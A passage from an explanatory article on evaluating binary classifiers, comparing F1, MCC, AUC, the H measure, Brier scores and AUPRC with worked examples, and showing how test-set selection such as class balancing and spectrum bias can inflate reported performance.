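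Lipton and colleagues proved that if a model has learned nothing and gives every case the same score, flagging every case maximizes its expected F1, however rare the positives are. In the example test set, flagging a random half of the cases gives an F1 of 0.091, and flagging all of them gives 0.095. But at r = 5, flagging all of them costs nearly four times as much as flagging none.

This can happen in practice when a system assigns many labels at once. Lipton and colleagues studied the tagging of biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms, most of them rare. If the system lacks the information to predict a rare term, tuning the threshold for the best F1 on that term leads the system to attach the term to many articles, most of which it doesn't fit.

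### Equal F1, different products

*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) compares two classifiers that both have an F1 of 0.769 on the same 1,000 cases, of which 300 are positive. The first has a precision of 94% and a sensitivity of 65%, so it misses 105 positives and raises 12 false alarms. The second has a precision of 65% and a sensitivity of 93%, so it misses 20 positives and raises 148 false alarms.

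The two classifiers tie because the formula gives r = 1.6 at an F1 of 0.769. Each miss then counts as much as 1.6 false alarms, so the second classifier's 85 fewer misses exactly offset its 136 extra false alarms. At r = 9, the first classifier's total cost would be 957 and the second's 328.

Christen and colleagues show that F1, often described as giving precision and sensitivity equal importance, is also an ordinary weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on the results. The lower of the two always gets more weight, so sensitivity gets a weight of 59% for the first classifier and 41% for the second. They conclude that anyone reporting F1 should also report precision and sensitivity.

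F1 doesn't depend on true negatives, and it changes when the two classes swap names. Both properties also affect the threshold. If the makers of the example classifier called the 9,500 negatives "positive" and maximized F1 for that class, they would get 0.886 at A, 0.967 at B and 0.979 at C. They would choose C instead of B, and the implied r would drop from 2.8 to slightly under 1. Lipton and colleagues note that researchers have used F1 to evaluate the classification of tumours as benign or malignant, where both kinds of error are harmful and the choice of positive class is partly convention.

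### When F1 is a good choice

F1 comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines, where ignoring true negatives is an advantage. C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook developed the measure for judging a set of retrieved documents. The true negatives are the irrelevant documents that the engine correctly left out. Their number may be unknown, and adding a million more irrelevant documents to the collection shouldn't improve the engine's score if it still leaves them all out. Van Calster and colleagues otherwise advise against F1 but make an exception for tasks of this kind, such as finding lesions in a scan, where nobody can count the lesion-free places that the software correctly ignored.

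*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (Sumpter, 2026) adds a practical defence of F1. Padding the test set with very easy negatives raises some metrics but not F1, because the product never flags those cases. Sumpter complains, though, that nobody can explain an F1 of 0.53 in words. He proposes reporting precision at the threshold where a randomly chosen flagged case and a randomly chosen positive are equally likely to have the higher score. A team that worries more about misses could lower the threshold until the positive has the higher score 60% of the time. This is easier to explain than F1, but 60% isn't a cost ratio either, and the team would still have to work out which one it implies.

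F1 ignores true negatives, which can be defended for search engines but not for most products that make decisions about people. Christen and colleagues point out that the number of healthy patients a cancer classifier correctly identifies matters a great deal to those patients. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls the measure "unsuitable for use in most contexts". As one remedy, *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) proposes a single cost score in which the user enters the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm.

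### F-beta, the Matthews coefficient and macro-averaging

F-beta is a version of F1 with a setting, β, for people who care more about one kind of error:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity)

Van Rijsbergen described β as the weight a user gives to sensitivity relative to precision, so a team that thinks misses are twice as bad as false alarms might set β = 2. But by the argument about flagging one more case, maximizing F-beta implies r = (1 + β²) / F-beta − 1. The example classifier's best F2 is 0.62, at B, which makes r about 7, so a miss counts as about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. Even for a perfect model, r would be 4. Raising β does raise r, as intended, but anyone who knows r well enough to choose β could use r directly.

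The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the flags and the true classes, and is 1 for perfect classification. Its defenders point out that, unlike F1, it uses all four counts and doesn't change when the classes swap names. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, adds that every kind of random guessing scores 0, which gives a clear baseline. He quotes two advocates, Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, who want all scientific communities to prefer the MCC, but he also shows that an additional error can sometimes raise it. Like F1, the MCC implies a cost ratio that the user hasn't deliberately chosen. For the example classifier, that ratio is about 3.5.

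| Metric | A | B | C | Implied r at its best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 93.75% | **96.05%** | 1 |
| Youden index | **0.70** | 0.65 | 0.39 | 19 |
| F1 | 0.32 | **0.53** | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| F1 with the classes swapped | 0.886 | 0.967 | **0.979** | 0.96 |
| F2 | 0.52 | **0.62** | 0.44 | 7.1 |
| MCC | 0.36 | **0.51** | 0.50 | 3.5 |

For products that sort cases into several classes, macro-averaging means calculating a metric for each class and taking the plain average, so a class with 50 cases counts as much as one with 5,000. This treats a mistake on a rare class as more serious in proportion to the class's rarity. The usual reason given is that rare classes would otherwise barely affect the result. With two classes, macro-averaged sensitivity is the same as balanced accuracy.

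The weight a metric gives to each kind of error may be what a tester wants, but few testers say so. Opitz examined 42 papers describing classification contests at SemEval, an annual language-processing event, and found that only about 11% gave a sensible argument for their metric. Some did not even make the formula clear, because two calculations are called "macro F1" and their results can differ by as much as 0.5. One team learned too late that the organizers were using the other formula.

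The choice of metric also affects which system ranks first. In a contest with 37 systems that labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the organizers ranked the entries by macro-averaged sensitivity, and two systems tied for first place at 68.1%. One of them found 88% of the tweets in one class but 51% in another. A lower-placed system had better accuracy than either winner and found between 64% and 70% of the tweets in each class.

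### Proper measures and the recalibration of ADNEX

A related problem arises when a team chooses a sensible threshold but then judges the model by one of these metrics.

A measure is proper if wrong probabilities never score better on average than the correct ones, and strictly proper if they always score worse on average. It is improper if a model can improve its average score by giving wrong probabilities.

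Suppose each patient in a group has a 30% risk of a disease, and the threshold is 10%. A model that correctly scores them at 0.30 flags them all, and its accuracy is 30%. A faulty model that scores them at 0.05 flags none of them, and its accuracy is 70%. A 10% threshold implies that a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm (r = 9), but accuracy counts the two errors equally, so the faulty model scores higher. According to Van Calster and colleagues, accuracy avoids this problem only at a threshold of 50%, and balanced accuracy and the Youden index avoid it only at a threshold equal to the prevalence. Those thresholds match the cost ratios that the metrics imply.

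The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It is strictly proper, and for these patients it is 0.21 for the correct model and 0.27 for the faulty one. Net benefit is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls.

Van Calster and colleagues showed the effect on real data when they recalibrated ADNEX, which raised the women's scores while the threshold stayed at 10%.

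| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers observed / cancers predicted | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.9% | 70.0% |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| MCC | 0.625 | 0.480 |

Recalibration improved the probabilities but made most of the summary classification metrics much worse. Someone who looked only at accuracy, F1 or the MCC would have rejected it.

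Higher scores put more women above the 10% threshold. The model caught 427 cancers instead of 414, but it also flagged 269 benign tumours instead of 164. That is 13 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so accuracy fell because the model made 92 more errors in total. But it added only about eight false alarms for each additional cancer caught. Doctors who use a 10% threshold accept up to nine, so by their standard the change was narrowly worthwhile.

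Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model on the same women they used to evaluate it, so the ratio of observed to predicted cancers was bound to be 1.00 and some of the improvement was automatic. But the recalibration adjusted only two numbers, which leaves little room for overfitting to 894 patients. The tiny gain in net benefit is a better reason for caution. A doctor who would accept only seven false alarms per cancer would prefer the old flags, but that doctor's threshold should be 12.5%, which the recalibrated scores make possible.

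Van Calster and colleagues also check whether each measure either leaves costs out entirely or accounts for them properly. The journal version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers 32 measures. Seventeen pass both tests, and F1 is the only one that fails both.

A measure that passes still depends on assumptions about costs. Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score equals the average cost of a model's errors over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Half of those thresholds are above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. A hospital screening for cancer would not use thresholds that high, but they could still change which of two models it ranks higher.

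## AUC and the precision-recall curve: measuring ranking without a threshold

A team often has to compare models before anyone has chosen a threshold. A supplier may sell to clinics that weigh errors differently, or a bank may expect the cost of its errors to change with the economy. Accuracy, F1 and net benefit all need a threshold, so researchers use measures that summarize performance across all thresholds. The most common is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative.

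According to Flores and colleagues, the ROC plot came out of post-war research on radar signals. Psychologists adopted it, then radiologists, and in 1989 a researcher proposed it for machine learning, where it suited developers whose methods ranked cases well but gave badly calibrated scores. In a 2013 paper on when AUC is suitable for judging a classifier, Hand and Anagnostopoulos estimated that more than 6,000 papers a year were using AUC. Retail banks in Britain and the EU mostly judge their credit scorecards by the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, or 0.81 for the example classifier.

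### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Dividing all the example classifier's scores by 100 would therefore leave its AUC at 0.904, even though the product would then flag nobody at r = 5.

Flores and colleagues reran a simulation of a disease that affects one person in five. A well-calibrated test and a test that severely underestimates risk both have an AUC of 0.75, but at a 10% threshold their net benefits are 0.12 and 0.04, respectively. Treating everybody without testing has an AUC of 0.5 and a net benefit of 0.11, so it is better than using the second test.

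Besides leaving out calibration, AUC leaves out how bad each kind of error is. Usefulness depends on this, so Van Calster and colleagues say that no value of AUC makes a model useful. The example classifier is perfectly calibrated and has a high AUC, but if false alarms are more than about twice as bad as misses, the best policy is still to flag nobody. Labels such as "good" for an AUC above 0.8 don't account for this.

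### A rival with a lower AUC

Suppose a second supplier offers a rival to the example classifier. On the same 10,000 cases, its sensitivity is 60%, 70% and 80% at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 20%. Its scores are also calibrated.

| | Example classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at 1% false positives | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity at 5% false positives | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity at 20% false positives | 90% | 80% |
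| AUC | 0.904 | 0.86 |
| Lowest total cost at r = 1 | 395 | 295 |
| Lowest total cost at r = 5 | 1,225 | 1,095 |
| Lowest total cost at r = 10 | 1,975 | 1,975 |
| Lowest total cost at r = 20 | 2,900 | 3,475 |

Choosing by AUC would rule out the rival, even though at a 1% false positive rate it finds 300 positives and the example classifier finds only 200, with 95 false alarms each. The rival is cheaper for any r from about 0.3 to 7.6. Between 7.6 and 14.25, both products work best at a 5% false positive rate, where they perform identically. The example classifier is cheaper only when r is above 14.25.

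The gap in AUC comes almost entirely from a part of the curve that few products use. The rival's AUC is 0.0425 lower, and 0.040 of that gap comes from false positive rates above 20%, where the example classifier would flag more than 2,350 of the 10,000 cases. AUC averages sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so that region gets four-fifths of the weight.

The two ROC curves cross, which is common. In *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), the statistician David Hand cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets. Only one dataset had a classifier whose curve was best throughout. Hand explains that people usually compare models of similar quality, often successive versions of the same model, and one such model is unlikely to be better than the other along the whole curve.

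### Hand's objection

Hand thought that AUC had a worse problem than crossing curves. If nobody knows r but people have some idea of which values are likely, they can find the best threshold for each value, calculate what the model's errors cost there, and average those costs, giving likelier values more weight. Hand showed that AUC amounts to an average of this kind, but its weights come from the model's own scores, with each threshold counting in proportion to the number of cases that have that score.

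For calibrated scores, Flores and colleagues write the relationship as

AUC = 1 − average cost / (2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence)).

The average cost uses each case's score s in turn as the threshold, with a cost of s for a false alarm and 1 − s for a miss, so r = (1 − s) / s. Each threshold gives a cost per case, and the average cost is the mean of these values over all the cases. For the example classifier it is 0.00912, and 1 − 0.00912 / 0.095 = 0.904, the same AUC as before.

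The weights for the two products are as follows.

| Band | Example classifier: r | Weight | Rival: r | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 0.5 | 3% | 0.3 | 4% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5% | 7.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 14 | 15% | 28.5 | 15% |
| 4 (lowest) | 152 | 77% | 76 | 77% |

Comparing the two by AUC therefore means judging the example classifier mostly as if a miss were 152 times as bad as a false alarm, and the rival mostly as if it were 76 times as bad. But the harm of a miss doesn't depend on which product made it. Hand likens the AUC comparison to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing only the numbers.

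Hand's remedy, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model. The default weights are highest at a threshold of 0.5 and fall to zero at thresholds of 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the model is no better than having no model, and 1 means it is perfect. The rival scores 0.43 and the example classifier 0.28, the reverse of their order by AUC.

That default also has a problem. A threshold of 0.5 means r = 1, whereas a cancer screening programme would want most of the weight on much lower thresholds. Hand accepts this, and recommends that people who know more about their costs choose their own weights but also report the default version so that others can make comparisons.

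### Replies to Hand

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) point out that Hand's objection doesn't affect AUC as a measure of ranking. The chance that a positive scores higher than a negative means the same thing for every model. The objection applies only when someone uses AUC to summarize how well a model will classify cases.

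They also defend that second use. Hand assumes that people always pick the best threshold for their costs, which Flach and colleagues consider too optimistic, since users may not know how to find it and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They instead suppose that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case. The relative weight of the two error rates comes from a separate draw in which all weights are equally likely. The expected loss is then

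1/4 + (1 − AUC) / 2,

and the formula is the same for every model. It gives 0.298 for the example classifier and 0.319 for the rival. Even a perfect ranking loses 0.25, because many of the randomly chosen thresholds are bad ones.

The mathematics is right and makes AUC coherent, but it describes a user who ignores costs when setting the threshold, unlike a hospital or bank that has thought about its errors. Flach and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that the H measure's default weights are no less arbitrary than weighting all thresholds equally.

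Hand and Anagnostopoulos later showed that the inconsistency doesn't depend on costs, because it also appears when AUC is read as an average share of correct classifications. But they found that AUC is coherent when staff can investigate only a fixed share of cases. The threshold should then depend on the model's scores, because it has to select the right number of cases, and AUC measures the average result over different possible shares.

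AUC ranks models by their average sensitivity when every share of patients reviewed, from 0 to 100%, has the same weight. Hand's formula for that average is prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUC, which gives 88% for the example classifier and 84% for the rival. But few hospitals would review half of their patients, let alone 90%. The rival finds more positives at any capacity below 825 reviews, and with 500 reviews it finds 312 to the example classifier's 258. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC when capacity is limited but not known in advance. When the capacity is known, counting the positives each model finds within it is enough, since precision, sensitivity and net benefit all put the models in the same order.

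### The Brier score and its bounded version

The Brier score also averages costs over thresholds, but with the same weights for every model. Charge 2t for a false alarm and 2(1 − t) for a miss, use t as the threshold, and average the cost per case over every t from 0 to 1. The result is the Brier score. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 in their main theorem but keep it in the proof.)

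The example classifier's Brier score is 0.0315 and the rival's is 0.0263, so the rival is better, as it was by the H measure. Giving all 10,000 cases a score of 0.05, the prevalence, would produce a Brier score of 0.0475. The example classifier's Brier score is 34% lower than that and the rival's is 45% lower, a reduction known as the Brier skill score. Unlike AUC, the Brier score also gets worse when calibration is bad. Dividing the example classifier's scores by 100 would raise its Brier score to 0.0496, which is worse than giving every case a score of 0.05.

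In 2017 Assel and colleagues criticized the Brier score for including thresholds no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues reran their simulation with a million cases and added a bounded Brier score that covers only thresholds from 5% to 20%. Some of the results are:

| Simulated test | AUC | Brier | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Bounded Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
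| Well calibrated | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Treat everybody | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so the ordinary Brier score ranks the highly specific test first and the highly sensitive test fourth of the five. At thresholds from 5% to 20%, the highly sensitive test is the most useful, and the bounded Brier score ranks it first. The four real tests have nearly the same AUC.

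The bounded score for thresholds between a and b is the difference between two Brier scores, divided by b − a. The first is computed after raising every score below a to a and lowering every score above b to b. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is computed the same way but with the outcomes in place of the scores. Between 2% and 6%, a range that might suit a screening programme, the example classifier gets 0.0248 and the rival 0.0319. The example classifier is now better, because these thresholds correspond to values of r between 16 and 49.

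In the breast cancer comparison by Flores and colleagues, the model with the lowest cost over the range of thresholds doctors use had an AUC of 0.591. Two older models had AUCs of 0.601 and 0.606, so choosing by AUC would have meant choosing one of those. Flores and colleagues also give a bounded version of log loss, a related measure that puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

### The dispute over rare positives

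Many researchers believe that AUC makes models look too good when positives are rare, and that the precision-recall curve is a better guide. This curve plots precision against sensitivity, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Most people estimate it by average precision, which multiplies the precision at each threshold by the extra share of positives found there and adds up the results. For the example classifier this is

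0.40 × 0.678 + 0.30 × 0.424 + 0.20 × 0.191 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.44.

The rival's average precision is 0.53, so switching from AUC to AUPRC would change which product a buyer chose.

*TRIAGE*, a framework for reporting on clinical AI models, takes the usual position that ROC-based evaluation can look optimistic for rare conditions and that precision-recall evaluation often tells clinicians more. If the example classifier's positives become ten times rarer, with 500 among 100,000 cases, while its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, AUC is still 0.904. A doctor who saw only the AUC would not know that precision at C had fallen from 68% to 17%, making about five out of six flags false alarms. Average precision also falls, from 0.44 to 0.09.

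*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, also takes class imbalance into account. A large group of experts developed the guide over several rounds of consultation. Users first describe their problem in a "fingerprint", which includes class imbalance among other properties and helps determine which metrics they should use.

Van Calster and colleagues disagree that imbalance is a reason to switch. They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for AUC), because it measures how well a model separates two groups and does so equally well when one group is small. They argue that AUPRC is usually lower because it measures something else, a mix of ranking and prevalence. They add that it has no simple interpretation and leaves out true negatives, which matter in medicine. Van Calster and four others co-wrote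 both papers. The disagreement may be partly about scope, since *Metrics Reloaded* also covers finding objects in images, where nobody can count true negatives.

Both sides are right about the arithmetic. Average precision does show false alarms that AUC hides, but the precision at the chosen threshold would show them more clearly. A team could also report both AUC and average precision, as *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) does. That paper also divides average precision by prevalence, which is the average precision a random ranking would have. For the example classifier, this ratio is about 9. With ten times fewer positives it is about 18, even though the flags are much less reliable, so the ratio is also hard to interpret without the prevalence.

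### Which mistakes AUPRC rewards fixing

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves three theorems about which of the two metrics to use when choosing between models.

The first theorem expresses both measures in terms of false positive rates. Using each positive's score as the threshold gives one false positive rate per positive, and AUC is one minus the average of these rates. For AUPRC, each rate is first divided by the share of all cases that the model flags at that threshold, and the average is multiplied by the share of negatives before being subtracted from one. The example classifier flags 2.95% of cases at C and 23.5% at A, so a given false positive rate counts about eight times as much at C as at A in AUPRC.

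The second theorem is about correcting a single mistake, meaning a negative ranked immediately above a positive. Swapping the two raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top, whether or not positives are rare. With 500 positives, correcting a mistake between the two highest-ranked cases adds 0.001 to average precision. If the mistake is around rank 2,350, with 450 positives down to that point, the correction adds about 0.00000016, which is about 6,000 times less.

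The third theorem concerns two groups of people with different prevalences. If the model is calibrated for the lower-prevalence group, then as that group's prevalence approaches zero, it becomes certain that the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC most involves only people in the other group. A team that tunes a model for AUPRC may therefore improve it mainly for the higher-prevalence group.

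McDermott and colleagues first tested this on two simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, starting from a model with an AUC of about 0.85. In one experiment they repeatedly made whichever correction raised the chosen metric most. In another they shuffled the scores slightly, picked the best of 15 shuffles by that metric, and repeated this 25 times. Optimizing AUC improved both groups together. Optimizing AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in the shuffling experiment the ranking within the 1% group got worse. The shuffling experiment shows how the effect works, but it is a poor guide to the effect's size because it had only 100 people in each group, and so about one positive in the 1% group.

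They then trained many models on four standard datasets, about income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and race. Where the groups had similar prevalences, the results were mixed. Where prevalences differed more, a high overall AUPRC was associated with a larger advantage for the higher-prevalence group than a high overall AUC was. The effect grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905, from only eight comparisons). The differences in prevalence were all smaller than in the simulation, which may be why the effects were mild.

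They advise choosing between the two metrics by the costs of errors. They recommend AUPRC for a search for promising drug molecules, where each false alarm leads to an expensive experiment and no group of people can be treated unfairly. They recommend AUC for cancer screening, where the important mistakes are the positives with low scores. The two invented products fit this advice. The rival, which has the higher AUPRC, is cheaper when r is 5, and the example classifier, which has the higher AUC, is cheaper when r is 20. But anyone who knows r that well can compare the costs directly.

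McDermott and colleagues also recommend AUC when nobody knows how a model will be used, because it gives every correction equal credit. Hand would not consider this neutral. Equal credit still produces the weights in the earlier table, with three-quarters of them at an r of 76 or 152. If the scores are calibrated, a bounded Brier score over a wide range of plausible thresholds seems a better choice.

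To find out how the belief spread that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better summary when positives are rare, McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million scientific papers with the help of language models. They found 424 that repeat it. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and 135 of the other 257 cite only papers that don't make the claim. The paper they cite most often, 144 times, recommends looking at the precision-recall curve when positives are rare but never makes this claim about the area under it.

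### Partial AUC and sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate

Another response to the problems of AUC is to measure the area under only the useful part of the ROC curve. This partial AUC might cover false positive rates from 0 to 5%. For the example classifier, the area is 0.024 out of a possible 0.05, an average sensitivity of 48% over that range. The rival's area is 0.029, an average sensitivity of 58%, so the rival now scores higher.

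Testers can also measure only the area above a minimum sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, whose partial AUC above 80% sensitivity is 0.14 out of a possible 0.20. They don't recommend it, because a minimum sensitivity isn't based on how serious each kind of error is. Flores and colleagues make a similar complaint about averaging sensitivity over a range of false positive rates. They worked out a version that limits the threshold instead, but the model's own scores would still determine the weights within those limits, so they concluded that the bounded Brier score was better.

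A simpler figure is the sensitivity at one low false positive rate, such as 1%. Researchers use it to evaluate membership inference tests, which try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A test that identifies a few people with near certainty seriously breaches their privacy, even if it does little better than guessing for everyone else. Its AUC could be close to 0.5, but its sensitivity at a very low false positive rate would reveal the problem.

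For the invented products, this figure is 40% for the example classifier and 60% for the rival. The comparison is fair when the number of false alarms limits a product, because both classifiers raise 95. But fixing the false positive rate doesn't determine r. A 1% rate is best for the example classifier if r is between about 0.5 and 2.5, and for the rival if r is between about 0.3 and 7.6.

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms. With 500 positives among 100,000 cases, a 1% rate produces 995 false alarms, nearly five for every positive the example classifier finds. Measuring sensitivity at very low rates also requires a very large test set. At 0.1%, the 9,500 negatives in the example test set allow only nine false alarms, so a few unusual negatives could change the measured sensitivity considerably.

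### Which metrics researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2024 conference papers and found that the choice of metric depended heavily on the field. The shares below are of papers with binary classifiers.

| Conference | Accuracy | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML (machine learning) | 55.8% | less common than accuracy | 8.7% |
| FAccT (fairness) | 61.3% | less common than accuracy | 2.9% |
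| CHIL (health) | 33.6% | 78.8% | 27.7% |

Measures such as the Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, to extract the metrics, and a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check the papers that had binary classifiers. They also checked a handful of papers themselves and found the results for accuracy, AUC and AUPRC reliable.

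Flores and colleagues also asked Sonnet whether each paper's decisions were independent or limited by a fixed capacity, the case where they recommend AUC. The answers suggested that independent decisions were far more common, but the researchers left this result out of their summary figures because the question required more complex reasoning.

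## Choosing which cases go into the test set

Every figure so far for the example classifier comes from the same 10,000 cases. A different selection would give the same model different figures, and the people who make the selection often want the model to look good. Some selections raise precision and leave AUC unchanged, while others raise AUC and leave precision unchanged, so choosing the right metric doesn't solve the problem.

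### Balancing the classes

Testers often use equal numbers of positives and negatives. Suppose the makers of the example classifier keep all 500 positives but only a random 500 of the 9,500 negatives. On average, the sample will contain 5 negatives from band 1, 20 from band 2, 75 from band 3 and 400 from band 4.

| | 5% positive | 50% positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| Sensitivity and specificity at B | 70%, 95% | 70%, 95% |
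| Precision at A | 19% | 82% |
| Precision at B | 42% | 93% |
| Average precision | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Best F1 | 0.53 (B) | 0.86 (A) |
| Best MCC | 0.51 (B) | 0.70 (A) |
| Best accuracy | 96% (C) | 85% (A) |

The model is the same in both columns. Precision rises because removing negatives cuts the false alarms at A from 1,900 to 100. Accuracy falls at B and C because it now depends much more on sensitivity. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, warn that the MCC also shifts with prevalence, "despite its reputation for robustness".

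Balancing also changes which threshold looks best, and F1, the MCC and accuracy all select A on the balanced set. Even a team that knows its cost ratio can choose the wrong threshold if it minimizes cost on that set. At r = 5, A costs 350 and B costs 775 on the balanced set, but in the real mix of cases A costs 2,150 and B costs 1,225. Recalibrating on the balanced set would lead to the same mistake, because 100 of its 175 cases from band 3 are positive, which would raise the band's score from 0.066 to 0.57.

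### Adding easy negatives

AUC is sensitive to a different choice. For each negative, some share of the positives score higher (counting ties as half), and AUC is the average of these shares over all the negatives. A negative that ranks below every positive has a share of 100%, so adding negatives like this pulls the average towards 1:

new AUC = 1 − (1 − old AUC) × (old negatives / all negatives)

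Adding 9,500 negatives that the example classifier always ranks last raises its AUC to 1 − 0.096 × 0.5 = 0.952, and adding about 81,700 raises it to 0.99. Adding 9,500 also raises specificity at A from 80% to 90%, because the number of negatives doubles while false alarms stay at 1,900. Precision, F1 and average precision don't change, because no useful threshold flags the added cases.

A test set can overstate a model's performance even when nobody intends to mislead. A hospital testing a model that looks for pneumonia in emergency patients might add X-rays from employees' routine health checks to its test set. Those X-rays would belong there if the product were meant for health checks. In a test for the emergency department, they raise the AUC without making the product any better at telling pneumonia from the other illnesses that bring people there.

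### Leaving out difficult cases

Testers also remove cases, for example because an image is blurred or because experts disagree about the diagnosis. The model is likely to get many of these cases wrong. The example classifier makes 625 errors at threshold B. Suppose the testers discard 340 of these misclassified cases as ambiguous, 90 of them misses and 250 false alarms. Removing only 3.4% of the test set would then raise sensitivity from 70% to 85% and precision from 42% to 61%.

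In practice, the excluded cases won't all be errors, but readers can't judge the effect unless the testers report what they removed. *Distinguish the Value of the Benign Nevus and Melanomas Using Machine Learning*, a review of 29 studies of skin cancer models, found that six studies had excluded low-quality images and the other 23 did not report image quality. *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound* found that studies often described their exclusion criteria poorly, and that several did not say whether they had enrolled patients consecutively or at random.

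Some exclusions are harmless. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for testing prostate biopsy software, explains that some tissue slides are missing because institutions discard slides after a set period, such as ten years. Those slides are missing for a reason unrelated to how hard they are to read. Excluding blurred images is also reasonable if the finished product will reject them, but the testers should then report how many it rejects, because somebody will have to examine those patients another way.

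### Clearly sick people against clearly healthy ones

A more drastic form of selection is to include only patients with advanced disease and healthy volunteers. Severe disease is easier to detect, which raises measured sensitivity, and healthy people rarely have the other conditions that cause false alarms, which raises measured specificity. The resulting error is called spectrum bias, because the test set covers only the two ends of the range of patients a doctor sees.

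Epidemiologists have compared studies that evaluated the same medical test in different ways to measure how much such designs inflate results. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, (TP × TN) / (FP × FN), which is 44 for the example classifier at B. A 1999 analysis of 218 test evaluations found that the ratio was 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) when researchers compared a diseased group with a separate control group as when they studied a normal clinical population. A 2006 analysis of 487 studies found that it was 4.9 times as high when researchers used severe cases and healthy controls. But only five studies had that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the earlier estimate is the better guide. The 2006 analysis also found ratios 1.5 times as high when researchers had not enrolled patients consecutively, and 1.6 times as high when they had collected the data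 retrospectively.

If B's figures came from a design of this kind and its diagnostic odds ratio of 44 was inflated threefold, its true specificity at 70% sensitivity would be 86% instead of 95%. At a prevalence of 5%, its precision would be 21% instead of 42%.

AI studies show similar gaps. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* (Gaelzer, Batista and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of models that look for heart attacks in ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity. Sensitivity was 92% in retrospective studies, which use existing records, and 66% in prospective ones, which enrol patients as they arrive. Precision was 80% in the retrospective studies and 48% in the prospective ones. Gaelzer and colleagues rated five of the ten studies at high risk of bias and attributed some of the overestimated accuracy to inappropriate exclusions.

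The mix of heart attack types may explain part of the gap. The models found 94% of STEMIs, which cause a distinctive change in the ECG, but only 65% of NSTEMIs, which are subtler. The prospective studies may have included more NSTEMIs. If so, the retrospective studies' sensitivity was higher partly because their patients were easier to diagnose, and a hospital should expect the same sensitivity only if its own patients are as easy to diagnose.

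Selection doesn't always make such a difference. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* compared 11 cohorts of selected patients with 11 cohorts of unselected patients. Sensitivity was 89% in the selected cohorts and 85% in the unselected ones, and specificity was 93% and 92%, respectively. The diagnostic odds ratio calculated from these figures is about 1.6 times as high in the selected cohorts, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

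*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* cautions that datasets built by vendors may contain more obvious disease, or images taken under better conditions, than a screening programme would encounter. A start-up that tests on more varied data may lose out to rivals that report higher accuracy.

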